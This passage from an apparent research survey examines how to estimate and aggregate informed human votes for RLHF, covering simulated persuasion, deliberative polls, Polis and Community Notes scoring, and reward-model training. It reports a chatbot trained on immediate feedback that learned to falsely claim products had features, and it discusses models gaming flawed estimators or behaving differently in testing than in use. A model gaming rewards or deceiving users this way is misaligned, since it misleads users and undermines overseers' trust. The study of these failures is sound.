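Richer records can probably improve the starting opinions, though predicting who will change their mind is a separate problem. Kreutner and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents built from long interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight language models each played the poster and judged every reply separately. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

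The models also erred in different directions. Exactly half the replies had succeeded, but the error rates imply that GLM-4.7 counted about 33% as successful and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%. An estimate of the informed share would therefore depend heavily on which model a developer used. Averaging over models would not solve this, because their judgements matched one another's more than people's. For instance, replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. However, a human stranger might also struggle to guess which reply would succeed, and some posters may never have acknowledged a reply that persuaded them.

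*DEBATE* (2025) records the private opinions of 2,788 people before and after they talked in 697 groups of four. Agents with no training on these data agreed with one another much faster than people did. Fine-tuning on the human data made the agents' stances follow people's more closely. Prediction was also easier when the model read the real conversation than when agents had to generate it. This is encouraging for ratings because the arguments in $A$ already exist, so a developer can predict how a rater would respond to them without simulating a debate.

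In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) changed the design of the agent instead. They first recorded how people's beliefs moved after each message from a chatbot trying to persuade them. About half barely moved, while the rest moved a lot early on and then drifted partway back, so an agent that always moved by the average amount would resemble neither group.

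Their agent keeps a small network of beliefs. For example, its belief that social media make people stupid depends partly on its belief that short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each incoming message into separate claims and marks which beliefs each claim bears on. A fixed rule, rather than the language model, then determines how much the probabilities change, and a language model writes the reply. The structure resembles Deliberati's chain from evidence through a premise to the verdict.

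The network made the most difference when the arguments were bad. Moore and colleagues replaced the persuader with a template that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". Ordinary language-model agents moved about eight points further in response to this repetition than to real arguments from GPT-5. One agent's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3% to 92% after the repetition, but stayed at 3% after GPT-5's arguments. Agents with the network moved about seven points less for the repetition than for the arguments. How far they moved also depended much less on whether they were being persuaded for or against a proposition.

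A language model rated how human the conversations looked, giving the network agents 81 out of 100, real people 80 and ordinary agents about 65. The network agents were only slightly better than ordinary agents at predicting what particular people would end up believing. In data from 76 people on one proposition, the average error was 0.143 for the network agents and 0.145 for the ordinary ones, compared with 0.151 when another person with similar starting beliefs was used as the prediction. That human comparison is easy to beat, because one person is a noisy predictor of another. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal.

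Ordinary chatbots may also be too easy to persuade. When people debated chatbots in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the people's positions shifted by a statistically insignificant 0.12 points on an agreement scale relative to a control group, while the chatbots' positions shifted by 1.2 points. If these chatbots had stood in for raters, the arguments would have seemed about ten times as persuasive as they were.

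### Real people and a simulated discussion

A developer could also keep the real people and simulate only the discussion. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and one of 12 topics. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel.

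Participants rated policy proposals on their topic before and after the conversation. There were 65 proposals across the topics, all from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Just over half concerned how chatbots should behave, and the others covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in rating with the change in the original poll.

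Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations. The association was significant both for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01) and for the others (p = 0.02). It was not significant among the people who talked about travel, which suggests that discussing the topic mattered. However, that group was only a third as large, and finding an effect in one group but not the other does not prove that the two differ. The choice of model made little difference.

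This is the best evidence so far that a language model can reproduce part of what deliberation does, and it comes from people who changed their answers. A developer could observe a second vote far more cheaply with a ten-minute chatbot conversation than with a weekend event. But agreement on the direction of change across many proposals does not show that the final share on any one of them would be right.

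One reason for doubt is that the spread of opinion narrowed in the original polls but widened slightly after the chatbot conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the polls and stayed about the same with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tell people what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but did not test this. The spread matters because the informed share depends on how many people end up in favour. If three raters start at 4 on a ten-point scale, the average rises to 6 whether all three move to 6 or one moves to 10 and the others stay at 4, but all three end up in favour in the first case and only one in the second.

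### Finding arguments

Agents may be more useful for finding arguments than for voting on them. In the policy debates that Jang and colleagues ran with GPT-6 Sol, the average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first comment and 4.1 by the end. About three-quarters of agents gave reasons for both sides. A developer could add such arguments to $A$ and show them to real raters. Jang and colleagues recommend exploring this use, but they had no data on the arguments people make, so they could not check whether the agents had missed important ones.

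*Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) measures what fraction of the reasons in a simulated discussion appears in the short list of arguments that each voter sees. It does not try to predict votes, since each simulated voter has a preset opinion that determines its vote and that no argument can change. The fraction fell sharply when a coordinated group manipulated the ranking, but it fell less when the ranking gave more weight to links between arguments that many voters had proposed. A platform could run the same kind of test before asking real raters for a second vote, to find out how much of $A$ they would see.

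## Combining informed votes when raters still disagree

Deliberation doesn't reliably bring raters to the same verdict, even after they have heard all the arguments, so their votes still have to be combined. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) examined three large online deliberative polls. Two, run with Meta in 2022 and 2023, covered safety in virtual worlds and policies for generative AI. Participants rated proposals from 0 to 10 before and after deliberating, and a randomly assigned control group answered the same two surveys without briefing or discussion.

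Goyal and colleagues measured disagreement on each question by the variance of the ratings:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People who deliberated | 6,342 | 1,529 |
| People in the control group | 6,101 | 1,094 |
| Questions | 71 | 44 |
| Disagreement grew, with deliberation | 28 (39%) | 4 (9%) |
| Disagreement grew, control group | 2 (3%) | 1 (2%) |
| Median change in variance, with deliberation | −4.0% | −9.3% |
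| Median change in variance, control group | −6.8% | −5.8% |

Asking people twice brought them slightly closer on nearly every question. Deliberation had more varied effects. In 2022, disagreement on the typical question fell less with deliberation than without it, but in 2023 it fell more. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 earlier studies, in which about as many studies reported more polarisation as reported less.

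Information could divide raters who started out in agreement. Suppose 95 of 100 raters approve of the smooth answer about the congestion charge because none of them has opened the link. Once they learn that the page has no traffic figures, only 60 may still approve.

The third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities, had no control group, so it can't show whether deliberation changed the level of disagreement. But it does have transcripts, and groups that expressed more support for a proposal in discussion moved further towards it. The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples or anecdotes, while whether they said anything new made no detectable difference. These are correlations, but they raise a slight doubt about whether votes cast after deliberation are informed, because an anecdote can persuade people without giving them much evidence.

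### Three rules, three winners

Suppose that 100 raters have heard every argument about the congestion charge and agree on the facts. Seventy are drivers and thirty are bus passengers, and they want different things from an answer. Answer A is mostly about the cost to drivers. Answer B gives the traffic figures and mentions buses once. Answer C gives drivers' costs and bus journey times equal space. Raters may approve of more than one answer:

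| | Drivers who approve (of 70) | Passengers who approve (of 30) | All who approve (of 100) | Product of group rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 52 | 2 | 54 | 0.07 |
| Answer B | 68 | 10 | 78 | 0.33 |
| Answer C | 49 | 24 | 73 | 0.54 |

The simple average is the informed share, and B has the highest at 78%. But if the 52 drivers who approve of A also like it best, A would beat either of the others in a head-to-head vote, because those drivers are a majority. The last column is the product of the two groups' approval rates, and C has the highest.

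The three rules treat the same votes differently. The average counts every approval equally. Majority voting counts only which answer each rater prefers, so it makes no difference that most of A's supporters would also have accepted B. The product gives the 30 passengers about as much influence as the 70 drivers.

The product comes from Polis, an online platform where participants post short comments and vote on whether they agree with one another's. According to Megill, Barry and Small (2022), in *“Coherent Mode” for the World’s Public Square*, its uses include national decisions on regulating Uber and Airbnb. Polis sorts participants into groups by how they have voted. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines a comment's score as

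$$\prod_{g}\frac{\text{agrees}_g+1}{\text{votes}_g+2}$$

where $g$ runs over the groups. For answer C, this is 50/72 × 25/32, or 0.54. The added 1 and 2 set a group's estimated approval at one half if none of its members has voted. They also limit the power of very small groups. Three people who all vote against a comment cap its score at 0.2, whereas 300 who do so cap it at about 0.003.

This is meant to stop a large group from simply getting its way. But the result depends on how the software groups the raters, as The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. If the software had put all 100 raters in one group, B would have beaten C by 0.77 to 0.73.

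The name "group informed consensus" is also easy to misread, because "informed" means that the score takes account of group membership. The formula doesn't include what raters have read, so a comment can score highly even if nobody in any group knows the relevant facts. The votes in the table are simply assumed to be informed, whereas a developer would first have to estimate informed votes.

### Matrix factorisation in Community Notes

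Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), avoids sorting people into groups. Users write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, predict the rating of note $n$ by rater $u$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The first term is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, the second is this rater's leniency, and the third, $i_n$, is the note's general helpfulness. $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The model infers the viewpoints from the ratings alone, using matrix factorisation to place raters who judge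 notes alike close together.

A film recommender would use the whole prediction to decide what to show each person. Community Notes uses only $i_n$, the part that doesn't depend on viewpoint. In the 2022 version, a note qualified for publication if $i_n$ was at least 0.40.

In the congestion charge example, suppose that the model places drivers at 1 and passengers at −1, and that $\mu+i_u$ is 0.3 for everyone. The general term that fits the votes is then

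$$i_n=\frac{p_{\text{drivers}}+p_{\text{passengers}}}{2}-0.3$$

where each $p$ is a group's approval rate. This gives 0.10 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.45 for C, so only C passes. The number of people in each group has dropped out.

The fitting procedure also penalises large values, and it penalises the general terms five times as heavily as the viewpoints. If only drivers rated an answer and all of them approved, the votes alone could not show whether the answer was generally good or just appealed to drivers. The penalties make the model attribute five-sixths of the approval above the 0.3 baseline to viewpoint, leaving a general term of at most 0.12. A note therefore needs support from raters with different viewpoints.

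The groups don't always get equal weight, though, because the weights depend on where zero falls. If the model had placed drivers at 0.6 and passengers at −1.4, the same votes would give drivers 70% of the weight and passengers 30%, and B would come first, as it does with the simple average.

Wojcik and colleagues compared matrix factorisation with an earlier rule that selected notes if at least 84% of ratings were "helpful". They surveyed Twitter users, showing some a misleading tweet with a note and others the tweet alone. Notes selected by matrix factorisation made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for the earlier rule. Republicans rated these notes about ten points more helpful than notes chosen by the baseline methods, and Democrats about three. The researchers used the same survey to choose their algorithm, so the results may overstate how well it performs.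 In the next survey, its notes reduced agreement by 26%.

Raters' viewpoints may also differ along more than one line. In 2022, adding a second line to the model improved predictions only slightly, but when Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 212.9 million ratings in *Two Fault Lines*, a second line clearly helped. The first line separates left from right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least along the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful.

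### Agreement without information

Agreement across viewpoints is evidence that a judgement isn't partisan, but not that the judges were well informed. The general term includes whatever raters on both sides have in common, including mistakes. If no drivers or passengers open the link about the congestion charge, both groups may approve of the smooth answer, which would give it a high general term. A shared liking for irrelevant citations would have the same effect. The Global Brain algorithm therefore needs a separate step to estimate how comments change votes.

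The 2022 version could even remove better-informed raters. After a first round of scoring, it dropped raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched the provisional results. This filter and a similar check on people who had written notes together removed about half of all raters. The filter was meant to exclude poor raters, but it would also exclude someone who regularly opened the links and disagreed with everyone who hadn't. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a proposal to weight raters by demonstrated reliability instead.

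A developer could apply matrix factorisation to estimated informed votes, but viewpoints learned from first votes might no longer fit. Goyal and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how far people kept their positions relative to one another. In 2022, tau was 0.248 for those who deliberated and 0.296 for the control group, so about 62% and 65% of pairs of people stayed in the same order. The difference appeared on 69 of 71 questions, but the control group's order changed almost as much without any deliberation. Unstable answers may therefore be a bigger problem for these methods than realignment caused by arguments.

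### A veto for minorities

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose protecting every possible minority, so that nobody has to identify groups in advance. They use the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A coalition $T$ of the $n$ voters can block an option if all its members prefer every option in some set $S$ to it, and

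$$\mu(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}$$

Here $\mu(S)$ is the share of all options that belong to $S$. A coalition of 30% can block an option if its members all prefer more than 70% of the options to it. The core consists of the options that no coalition can block.

In the example, 28 passengers disapprove of answer A. To block A alone, they would have to prefer more than 72% of the options to it, but the other two answers make up only 67%. Eighteen drivers also disapprove of A. If all 46 of these raters prefer both B and C to A, the threshold falls to 54%, so together they can block A, the majority's favourite.

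Chooi and colleagues contrast this with the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements to express a group's common ground and chooses among them with Schulze, a majoritarian voting rule. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters consider the neutral statements interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, Schulze selects the insult. The proportional veto lets even a small minority block it.

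A language model can write more statements than anyone could rank, so Chooi and colleagues draw a random sample of them. They then repeatedly pick a random voter and delete the remaining statement that this voter likes least, until one is left. They prove that this statement is very likely to be in the core or close to it. The sample size needed depends on how close to the core the developer wants to get, not on the size of the population.

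One experiment tested a similar veto rule on 100 simulated voters at a time, giving each rule access to only 20 voters and 20 statements. The score was the smallest extra margin the blocking condition would need before nobody could block the chosen statement, so lower scores are better. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for the veto rule, 0.0108 for Schulze, 0.0865 for picking the statement with the most first choices, and 0.0609 for picking a statement at random. A language model played all the voters, so the test is better evidence about the rules than about how real people would vote.

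The guarantee also depends on which options the developer includes. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than the responses of 21 language models. If the candidate answers are all similar, a minority may have too few better options to block an answer it dislikes. A minority that believes a false claim about the congestion charge could also veto an accurate answer, which is a reason to estimate informed votes before applying the rule.

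### Keeping more than one answer

These rules can all select a single winner, but raters may find several answers acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963. Someone who knows the whole history could accept either year, depending on what the question meant.

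Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each of 107 prompts had three responses and three raters, who could accept any number of responses. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three raters accepted more than one response. Keeping only the most accepted response would have discarded the others, and on 44 prompts it would have required breaking a tie.

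The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Raters accepted 65% of all responses. If each rater had accepted each response independently with a 65% chance, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. A majority needed only two of the three raters. When Chua and colleagues required all three to accept a response, the figure fell to 21.5%. The study also collected only first votes, so it doesn't show how many responses would remain acceptable after raters had heard the arguments.

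It does show how much information a forced choice can lose. Raters accepted more than one response in 70% of cases, and a vote for the best one would not have shown that they also accepted others. A developer could keep every answer that most raters accept, but this would not necessarily protect minorities. In the congestion charge example, all three answers have majority approval, including A, which 28 of the 30 passengers reject. Requiring a majority within each group would leave only C.

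## Using the estimate as a training signal

Once a developer has estimated informed votes and chosen a rule for combining them, the results could take the place of first votes in RLHF. The whole procedure would run as follows:

1. The language model writes two or more answers to each prompt.
2. People or other models write arguments for and against each answer.
3. Raters compare the answers, and some of them also vote on the arguments.
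4. A statistical model estimates the informed share for each pair of answers.
5. The reward model learns to reproduce those shares.
6. The developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.
7. The trained model writes new answers, and raters vote again.

Most of this is ordinary RLHF. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes RLHF as a repeated loop, so even the return to the raters in step 7 is not new. Developers have also experimented with step 2 by having models write critiques. Votes on arguments are common on platforms such as Community Notes, but they are not a usual part of RLHF. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the preference datasets open to researchers typically contain prompts, responses, a label for the preferred response and often a timestamp. These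 records don't show which arguments a rater had read, so a developer would need to collect new data.

Only step 4 is untested. No published work appears to describe a developer estimating the informed votes of real raters and training a language model on the estimates. The closest evidence comes from methods that give raters more information before they vote.

### Fractional labels

For training, it is convenient to let the vote concern a pair of outputs, so that $V_i(S)$ is 1 if rater $i$ prefers X to Y after considering the arguments in $S$. The informed share $s$ is then the fraction of raters who would prefer X. The formula that RLHF uses to turn rewards into choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the gap $d=r(X)-r(Y)$. For one pair, the reward model minimises

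$$L(d)=-s\ln\sigma(d)-(1-s)\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d)-s$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(d)=s$, which gives

$$d=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If 70% of first votes prefer X, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the informed share is 40%, the gap is −0.41, and training pushes the language model towards Y instead of X.

Training a reward model on the estimate requires no new method. A single label of 0.4 for X over Y leads to the same fitted gap between their rewards as forty votes for X and sixty for Y. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. They also cite a finding that fitting one reward to the pooled votes of different people amounts to a Borda count, a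 voting rule that scores each option by how often voters rank it above the others. A developer who wants a different rule, such as one that protects minorities, has to apply it before fitting the reward.

The size of the gap matters as well as its sign. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) analyses how this penalty works when there are two possible answers. Let $\tau$ be the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the standard RLHF formulas imply that the ideal trained model gives X with probability

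$$\frac{s^{1/\tau}}{s^{1/\tau}+(1-s)^{1/\tau}}$$

With $\tau$ at 1, the model gives X as often as raters prefer it. With $\tau$ at 0.1, if raters prefer X 70% of the time, the model gives it 99.98% of the time, and if they prefer it 40% of the time, the model gives it 1.7% of the time. The same holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a reward model.

A weak penalty therefore magnifies small errors in the estimate. If the true informed share is 52% and the developer estimates 48%, the model gives X 31% of the time instead of 69%. In the earlier example, the 200 full reviews gave a confidence interval of 47% to 59%. The model would give X 23% of the time at the low end of that interval and 97% at the high end. That interval was for an average over thousands of votes, and an estimate for a single pair of answers would usually be less certain.

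### What first votes leave out

A developer might hope to avoid all this by collecting many more first votes. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, explains why that would not work. Xing assumes that each answer has a "deliberative reward", the value a rater would give it after processing all the relevant information. If $p$ is the share of first votes for X, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta+a\Delta$$

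Here $\Delta$ is the difference in deliberative reward, and $a$ is how much of that difference raters notice. The remaining term, $\eta$, covers habits such as choosing whichever answer comes first.

Raters may split evenly because the answers are equally good ($\Delta$ is zero), or because one is much better but raters can't easily tell ($a$ is close to zero). With two answers about the congestion charge, both might be fine, or nobody may have opened the link. Votes measure only the total $\eta+a\Delta$, so collecting more of them can't separate the two explanations. Even if the developer knows $a$ and there are no habits to correct for, the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better grows with $1/(a\Delta)^2$, so halving raters' attention quadruples it.

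Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. In an example Xing constructs, answers A, B and C have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, 60% of first votes prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. Every majority is right, but the best-fitting rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks above A because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

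The same arithmetic shows that correcting only some of the votes can make the ranking worse. Suppose raters pay equally little attention to all three pairs, so that 55% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 55% prefer B to C. A reward model fitted to these votes ranks the answers correctly. The developer then estimates the informed share for B and C alone, and correctly replaces 55% with 73%. The new rewards are about 0.66 for A and 0.71 for B, so the model now ranks B above A, even though the new label is more accurate. A developer who gathers arguments only for the most controversial pairs could run into this problem.

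Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes between 32 models on the website Chatbot Arena. About 4.2% of the variation in the models' win rates (measured as log-odds) was circular, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Chance would produce about 2.5%. This excess is weak evidence of uneven attention, because pooling users with different tastes can also cause circular results, and the excess was no longer clearly significant when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

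Response times might help to locate the pairs where raters are missing something. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people completed 31,854 trials in which they judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. The response time on a single trial carried some information about the size of the difference, while the choice carried almost none. But these people could see everything they needed, whereas someone rating a chatbot's answer may vote quickly and confidently because they never think of opening a link. A fast response therefore doesn't show that the rater noticed what mattered.

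### Raters who see a critique

The most direct remedy is to show the rater an argument and then ask for a vote. OpenAI researchers tried this with summaries in 2022 and with code in 2024, using a model called CriticGPT. In both cases, critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, although CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Neither experiment compared models trained on assisted votes with models trained on unassisted ones.

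In Xing's terms, a good critique increases $a$ for the comparisons where it matters. But a vote cast after a single critique is only $V_i(\{b\})$. In the earlier traffic example, approval after the critique was half the informed share, so a developer who trained on those votes would have penalised the answer too heavily. A critic rewarded only for finding flaws would often cause this error, so raters should also see the best available reply to the critique.

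Showing every argument to every rater is expensive. A developer could instead predict which raters are likely to change their votes after seeing the arguments, and show the arguments only to them. Since the prediction could be wrong, a random sample of the remaining raters would need to see the arguments too.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

Another option is to let raters find out what happens if they act on an answer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants this way. A simulated customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had three to choose from. The chatbot could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. Under ordinary RLHF, the customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the hindsight version, before rating the conversation, the customer chose whether to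 buy something and a language model simulated the outcome, for example by revealing whether the television had 8K resolution.

The training votes came from a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, that played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for each task. They scored the result by usefulness to the customer: −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

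With immediate feedback, customers' ratings rose during training while usefulness fell. One chatbot, a version of Llama 2 7B, finished with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average usefulness of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the same model was trained with hindsight feedback, its average rating was only 0.41, but its average usefulness was 0.18.

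Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another chatbot, Llama 3 8B, on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People first rated the two chatbots almost equally, but after learning the outcome they rated them more than a point apart. A developer who relied on the first ratings would have had little reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

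This is the closest published test of training on better-informed votes, and the results are encouraging. Unlike counterfactual consensus, it uses simulated outcomes instead of arguments people have offered, so it can reveal facts that the set $A$ does not contain. The voters in training were also simulated. Real people took part only in the evaluation, where they chose among fixed questions and read replies written in advance. The shop was also unusually simple, because a list of features settles whether a television has 8K resolution, while nobody has a similar list for the effects of a congestion charge.

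The hindsight method also has a protection that an estimator of informed votes would lack. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcome should not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot then can't improve the outcome by making the product sound better, even if the simulation is wrong. When they used the chatbot's own smaller model to simulate outcomes, usefulness fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. An estimator of informed votes must consider the answer and the arguments it attracted, so a language model could raise its estimated share by writing answers that are harder to criticise, for instance by leaving out any figure that a critic could check.

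### Training hard against an imperfect estimate

An estimator can be accurate on a model's current outputs but inaccurate on those it produces after training. The earlier estimator, for example, overrates the 30% of answers with irrelevant citations by 30 points, so random full reviews lower its estimate of the informed share from 62% to 53%.

The developer then trains the language model on the estimates. Adding an irrelevant citation is an easy way to increase the reward, so eventually every answer has one. Suppose the estimated share is now 75%. The old correction, based on accurate reviews of answers the model no longer writes, would lower this to 66%, an apparent improvement of 13 points. But the estimator now overrates every answer by 30 points, so the true share is 45%, eight points lower than before training.

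This is why step 7 is necessary. The developer has to collect new votes, arguments and random reviews on the answers the trained model produces, then refit the estimator before training again. Otherwise, the next round of training will reinforce answers that exploit the same error. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this exploitation, but it also slows real improvement.

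Liang and colleagues' results fit this account. With immediate feedback, Llama 2 7B scored −0.51 for usefulness when trained with DPO, which learned from a fixed set of comparisons. It scored −0.71 with a method that kept generating new answers and adjusting the chatbot to score higher on a reward model. The second method had more opportunity to exploit the faulty signal. With hindsight feedback, both methods reached 0.18.

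Choosing where to collect new votes is difficult. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* describes an early approach in which the developer trains several reward models and asks people about the comparisons where the models' predictions differ most. This helps with uncertainty caused by too few votes, but it would not help with irrelevant citations if all the models had learned from the same uninformed raters, because their predictions would then agree.

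A developer can look for some shared errors before training starts. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) studied panels of language models that judge answers. They proved for a simple mathematical model that agreement among judges alone cannot distinguish quality from a shared bias. Their method changes the surface of an answer, such as its length or formatting, while trying to preserve the content, and records how much each judge's score moves. It then gives less weight to the judges and score patterns that react most. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, the panel's accuracy with this method was 64.6%, compared with 59.6% for the best existing method they tested and 51.7% for a simple majority vote.

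A developer could apply Shin and Sala's kind of test to an estimator of informed votes, although their own work does not estimate them. If adding a link to a payment page raises the estimated informed share for the answer about the congestion charge, the estimator is flawed. The test catches only weaknesses that somebody has thought to check for, and training may exploit others.

### Coyne's three roles for raters

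Even an accurate estimate may be the wrong thing to train on, depending on why the developer asks for votes at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases that the developer has no time to consider.
- **Evidence.** Raters provide independent evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers.
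- **Authority.** Raters have some right to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the wider population.

A predicted vote can fill the role of extension fairly easily, because the vote it has to match is the developer's own informed vote, and the developer can check the prediction and overrule any mistake. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which selected raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. A system that predicted those researchers' considered judgements would serve the same purpose, and nobody would lose a say that they had before.

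Real votes are harder to replace with predicted ones when they serve as evidence about facts. Many independent raters who are each slightly better than chance can be reliable as a group, which is why Coyne thinks a majority label may be defensible for factual questions. But a thousand votes predicted by one estimator are not independent. If the estimator wrongly predicts that people will accept a claim about traffic, it will probably make the same mistake for most of the thousand, so counting them all adds little evidence.

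For evidence about preferences, Coyne recommends training on the share of votes instead of the majority, because the aim is to learn how opinion is spread. Predicted shares can work if random reviews confirm them. But the developer needs to decide which preferences to measure. If the question is whether people find an expression offensive, their present reaction may be what matters, and an estimate of how they would feel after a weekend of discussion would measure something else.

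An estimated vote is hardest to justify when votes are meant to carry authority. On Coyne's account, raters can acquire authority if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by them. Their votes then count because of who they are, whether or not they are correct. Similarly, a parliament would not record a vote for an absent member just because a model predicted it with 95% confidence.

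One of Coyne's examples of authority does involve predictions, though. In a system called jury learning, a model predicts how each rater in a dataset would label a comment, and the user chooses which groups make up the jury. The raters did label other comments themselves, but they don't choose the jury. It might be more convincing for a representative panel to approve the estimator itself, let it handle routine cases, and keep the power to reopen any of them. The panel would then have delegated its authority, much as governments do when they create independent agencies.

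Without a safeguard like this, a developer could use informed votes to avoid responsibility. Coyne warns about companies that claim to defer to raters while keeping control of the result. Estimating informed votes makes this easier, because the developer may choose the arguments, the group and the statistical model, then say that the public would have agreed.

Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and treating each according to its role. In the answer about the congestion charge, whether traffic fell by a fifth is a question of evidence. The tone is largely the developer's choice, and whether a chatbot should take sides is a question for someone with the authority to decide it. Estimated informed votes would be most useful for the question about traffic, where arguments can correct mistakes, provided that raters have some way to check those arguments.

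### Predicting the committee

Some people would go further and remove the raters altogether. In an online discussion about supervising advanced AI, one participant argued that an AI good at predicting physical systems could predict the verdict of a committee reviewing an AI's proposal, because the committee is itself a physical system. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet. The participant added that a real committee would be easier to manipulate than a prediction made inside the AI.

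A researcher on the other side asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. People would have to keep checking them, because values change and an AI might behave differently in testing than in use. The researcher accepted that people could do less once an evaluation had shown the AI predicted well.

The reply seems right about accuracy, because an AI's confidence in its own predictions can't replace comparing them with real verdicts. Fully reviewing a random sample of cases would allow that comparison with a reasonable amount of work. The two sides may therefore disagree less about whether to use the predictions eventually than about how much evidence is needed first. They would still disagree about authority, since a committee with a right to decide keeps that right even if someone learns to predict its decisions.

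Using a predicted committee instead of a real one prevents only some kinds of manipulation. A predicted committee cannot take bribes or give in to pressure during a meeting. But if a proposal contains a misleading argument that would persuade the real committee, an accurate prediction will be approval. An AI trained to win predicted approval would have the same incentive to write misleading proposals as one trained on real votes, and fewer people would read those proposals.

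## What arguments cannot settle when claims cannot be checked

A misleading argument does less damage when somebody can expose it, as a rater did in the earlier traffic example by opening the link. But sometimes no rater can check the claim. Suppose the answer about the congestion charge relies on sensor data that the council has never published. A critic points out that councils tend to exaggerate their successes, and a defender replies that this one has been reliable before. After hearing both arguments, raters think the claim is as likely to be true as false.

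Suppose also that a rater approves of the answer with probability 0.9 if they believe the claim and 0.2 if they don't. If raters think the claim has a probability $b$ of being true, the informed share is

$$0.9b+0.2(1-b)=0.2+0.7b$$

With $b$ at 0.5, this is 55%. If the same arguments would have come up whether or not traffic fell, the share is 55% either way, and a developer who estimated it perfectly would learn nothing about the claim. (True claims may attract better arguments than false ones, which is what experiments on debate try to find out.)

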